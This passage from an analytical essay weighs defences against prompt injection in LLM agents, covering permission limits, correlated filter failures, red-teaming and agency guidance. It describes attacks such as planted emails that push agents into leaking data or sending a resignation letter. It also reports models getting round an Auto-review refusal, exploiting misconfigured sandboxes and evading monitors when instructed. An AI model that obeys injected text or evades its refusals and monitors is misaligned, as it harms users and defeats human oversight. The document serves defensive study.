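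A developer can narrow such tasks. FIDES can have the reader choose from a fixed list, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. An attacker can then trigger the wrong item but can't add a new one. The agent could also show the user the to-do list and ask which items to carry out, which turns an open request into several specific ones. Both methods give up some of the freedom that makes an agent useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quoted in Willison (2025), acknowledges this and says its patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

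Open requests are also the easiest to hijack. On AgentDojo, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 79% of the time when the request left the action open and 32% when it specified everything. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE all kept the rate at or below 11% even for open requests, although AgentDojo has only four tasks of that kind. But Progent and DRIFT did so largely by restricting the agent to reading for many of these requests, which would also have prevented it from carrying out the items on the user's own list.

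## What trained resistance contributes inside a restricted system

Restrictions limit which actions an agent can take, but the agent still chooses among the permitted ones. An email assistant with read-only access can't mark a message about a deadline as read, but an injected instruction can still lead it to leave the deadline out of its summary. Training matters most in cases like this, where the restrictions allow the harmful action.

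### What the rules leave to the model

An office agent with permission to email colleagues and buy supplies can still send a salary file to the wrong colleague or order something nobody approved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests for such mistakes in realistic email, messaging, project management and sales applications. The tasks were deliberately confusing, with ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complex permissions, but each had a safe solution. Some runs included a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The table shows how often the agents caused unintended outcomes.

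| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

(Some rates exceed the overall rate, presumably because each covers only the tasks where that outcome was possible.)

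Astra did better without the policy than the older Sol did with it, so the model's own judgement made more difference than the policy. The policy is text in the model's prompt, so it works only if the model follows it. These tests included no attacker, so they measure how well a model chooses among its available actions, not how well it resists injection.

Another OpenAI test is closer to prompt injection. An agent with a browsing task could open a simulated message board, where posts urged it to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke failures, so Sol would probably fail less often in ordinary use. Permission rules would do little to stop an agent from complying with some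 of these requests, since any agent that can post a message can promise a favour.

Broad requests leave the most to the model's judgement. If a user asks an agent to deal with the day's email, the developer can't know in advance which actions the user wants. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its web browser with a built-in agent, OpenAI advises users to avoid such requests because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

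### When two layers fail together

Suppose a model obeys 10% of malicious emails and a second layer of defence misses 10%. If the two fail independently, the share that gets past both is

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

If the same emails defeat both, the share stays at 10% and the second layer adds nothing. In general,

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(second layer fails | model fails)

The last term is the second layer's failure rate on attacks that have fooled the model. A filter might catch 90% of all injections but only 20% of those that fool the model. In that case, 8% of attacks would still succeed, so developers need to test the second layer on the attacks that fool the model.

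When both layers have the same failure rate *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 10%, a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint failure rate of 5.5%, more than five times the rate for independent layers.

A model and a filter built on a similar model are likely to fail on the same attacks. They have learned from similar text and perhaps from the same known attacks, so a payload that passes for routine office mail with one will often pass with the other. The filter may also have less context. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, listed plausible tasks, and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to a compliance system.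 In testing, it worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time with one specific user request. A filter that reads only the email can't check whether the meeting took place. OpenAI reports that filters don't usually catch such attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

Building the filter on a different model from the one it protects should help, though it's unclear how much. Attacks that worked on the most resistant model in the 2025 competition often worked on the others too, but the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed seldom worked on a different model. An attacker who can test the whole system can also search for text that gets past both the filter and the model, as Zhan and colleagues did.

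Repeated attempts weaken layered defences even when the layers fail independently. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past every layer, an attacker with 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. VentureBeat reports that adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4.6 cut the breach rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The gain could be this modest even if the model and the safeguards had different weaknesses. At the published rate of 17.8% per attempt, 200 attempts against the model alone would produce about 36 successes, and a filter that independently caught 90% of those would still miss three or four.

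A permission check fails for different reasons than trained resistance does. If software limits payments to $10,000, an email can't trigger a $50,000 payment, however convincing it is or however many times the attacker rewrites it. The limit can still fail because someone set it too high, forgot a second payment tool or left a bug in the code, but rewording the email doesn't make any of these mistakes more likely.

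However, a 10% failure rate for a permission check might mean that the rules allow one in ten of the harmful actions an attacker could want. An attacker who knows the rules will choose one of those, leaving only the model to prevent it. The joint failure rate then goes back up to 10%, even though the model and the rules have nothing in common.

A hijacked agent could also look for gaps in the rules by itself. Ariel Fogel, in Poireault's report, described attacks in which the agent's own output redefined the boundaries of its sandbox. OpenAI tested a related behaviour in its coding agent, Codex, where a second model called Auto-review can refuse risky commands. OpenAI found that after a refusal, Sol tried to get round it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured set-up. Astra never tried to get round a refusal. Nobody had injected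 instructions into these runs, and a model that ignores refusals unprompted would presumably be more dangerous if an attacker hijacked it. Training a model to respect its limits therefore helps to keep those limits effective.

### Testing the comparison with spam and viruses

Prompt injection is most like spam in that the defender has to commit to a defence before the attacker chooses what to send. Spammers tested their messages on the services they meant to get past, and attackers can likewise test injections on the model that a victim's agent uses.

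Attacks on language models only partly resemble spam in how attackers rotate their tricks. Spammers went back to old words and formats after filters had stopped looking for them. Attackers on language models also keep finding new tricks, such as the fake chain of thought, but most of their old payloads have permanently stopped working. A model developer can keep old attacks in the training data, whereas SpamAssassin's developers deleted rules that no longer seemed useful.

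Fixed defences seem to become less effective over time against both malware and prompt injection. Malware detectors that nobody updated missed far more malware within a few years. The nearest evidence for language models comes from Kurakin and colleagues' agent swarm, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted copies of itself about twice as often as it resisted the more capable Gemini 4 Argon. An unchanged model can therefore become less secure as attackers get access to better models, even if nobody studies its particular weaknesses.

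The comparison with spam is most misleading about how much harm a mistake can do. If a filter misses 1% of 100 spam messages a day, the recipient has one message to delete. An agent that obeys 1% of 100 injections a day takes one action a day for an attacker. A failure rate that is excellent for a spam filter could therefore be unacceptable for an agent that can move money. Viruses are a closer match because a single infection can also do great damage, which is one reason companies supplemented virus detection with sandboxes and searches for existing infections.

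Other differences favour the defenders of language models. A developer can attack its own model before releasing it, with advantages over outside attackers. For Atlas, OpenAI trained an attacker that worked much like GPT-Red and could read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders never see. In one resulting attack, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The attacker also found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. Developers of spam filters had little comparable to this. Dalvi and colleagues designed a filter that accounted for spammers' changes in advance, but the researchers first had to specify what those changes might be.

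An automated attacker searches only within the scenarios its developers give it. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not covered. Preparing before release therefore reduces the attacker's advantage of moving second but doesn't remove it.

A model can also use its understanding of the user's task, which a word filter lacks. When a user asks for a summary of the inbox, the model can recognise that paying an invoice isn't part of the task. But attackers can exploit this ability by misleading the model with a false story, such as one about a compliance check, that would have no effect on a naive Bayes filter. Understanding the task also helps less when the lie is about the task itself, such as a new account number on a bill the user wants paid.

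A provider can update every copy of a hosted model at once. After OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of attacks, the company trained a new version of the Atlas agent against them and sent it to all users. This is an advantage over antivirus software on people's own computers, but not over webmail spam filters, which providers can retrain far faster than anyone can retrain and test a large language model. Attackers, however, can reuse one payload on many identical copies, and developers can't recall models whose weights people have already downloaded.

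OpenAI wrote in its Atlas post that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder objects that people can learn to spot scams, while only OpenAI can fix its model, so the comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users or makes the failures seem acceptable. The objection about responsibility is fair, because users can't retrain ChatGPT. But OpenAI does train its models to recognise deception, and the comparison also supports limiting what a deceived agent can do, as companies already do with employees.

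A more serious problem is that an agent is easier to practise on than a person. An attacker can try 300 versions of a story on an agent and reset it after each one, but a fraudster can't wipe an employee's memory between attempts. Separately, Willison objects to OpenAI's hope that people will one day trust an agent with their browser as they would a careful friend, because a friend who abuses that trust faces social consequences, while an AI system "cannot be held accountable for its actions".

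### Where the laboratories and agencies stand

None of the main organisations relies on training alone. They differ in how much they expect from it.

OpenAI is the most hopeful. It calls resistance to these attacks a "hard, open problem" on its page about prompt injections, but Wallace and colleagues expect a self-reinforcing cycle in which a stronger attacker trains a stronger model, which then helps train a stronger attacker. The results so far support them. On OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan also tested the model on 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence because the attacks came from outside OpenAI. But the attacks were fixed, and the tested version of Astra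 had safeguards enabled, which may account for some of the improvement.

The cycle could stall if the attacker runs out of successes to learn from. GPT-5.6 Sol already failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and PISmith learned nothing from defenders it could never beat. If OpenAI's attackers stopped finding weaknesses while outsiders kept breaking each new model with about the same effort, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI's view.

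In its products, OpenAI also limits what a deceived agent can do. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer caps refunds in software because some customers will inevitably mislead the worker. ChatGPT has a check called Safe Url, which looks for attempts to send information from a conversation to a third party. When it finds one, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI reports that training defeats most of the attacks it knows of before this check has to act, but that excludes any attacks nobody noticed. Training and the check work well together because a model that stops most attacks also spares users most of the warnings they might otherwise learn to ignore.

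OpenAI has also added automated monitoring to all of Astra's external work with tools. This layer is less independent because the material its monitors can read includes the model's own reasoning. Astra sometimes succeeded in tests where OpenAI told it to evade its internal monitors. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra would do so unprompted, but an injection could contain the same instruction.

Anthropic measures the layers separately. According to VentureBeat, its report on Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down attack success by type of agent, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. Customers can see from this that the safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the breaches within 200 attempts. Anthropic has also made its coding agent ask for approval less often, so security depends more on the model and on automated checks. The evidence would count against this approach if safeguards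 kept missing most of the attacks that fool the model, or if users who approve fewer actions had more serious incidents.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are less confident that defences will outpace attacks, because the progress that makes models harder to fool also makes them better attackers. They conclude that current defences may need "proactive, automated red-teaming to remain resilient". Google supplements Gemini's own resistance with other defences, which were switched off for the swarm study, and DeepMind researchers developed CaMeL, whose guarantees don't require a model to recognise an attack. Kurakin and colleagues' caution about training would look excessive if a future Gemini model almost always withstood swarms of its own copies, even when the attackers had far more queries and could save what they learned.

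The UK's NCSC focuses on reducing the damage prompt injection can do. David C advises organisations to make injection harder where they can, but to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency's interim advice of August 2026 is not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model. For riskier uses, the agency recommends a sandbox with network connections blocked by default where possible. It also advises short-lived credentials limited to the task and a way to halt the agent immediately. It warns that agents may find weaknesses in these controls, so even the sandbox needs monitoring.

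*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the fuller guidance that the NCSC wrote with its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, treats injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models. The NCSC's summary adds that agents can act faster than people can review their actions, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. This limits how much protection human approval can offer.

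David C fears a wave of breaches like the one that followed the spread of SQL databases on the web. If companies gave agents broad permissions for years and suffered few losses despite determined attacks, the NCSC's advice would begin to look too strict. A few months with few losses would be weak evidence, since criminals have only recently begun to build tools for these attacks.

Researchers who favour guarantees by design would go further than the NCSC. David C quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If ordinary software enforces this rule, no wording in a stranger's email can get round it. After reading the email, an assistant could do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't delete messages or open the user's files.

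The main evidence against this view is that agents using CaMeL and Progent completed far fewer tasks in some tests. People may switch off a defence that stops their agent from doing its job. If agents built on the best models still completed far fewer tasks under these defences, guarantees would suit only narrow tasks. The view would also be weaker if attackers came to do most of their harm through permitted actions, such as changing what an agent tells its user.
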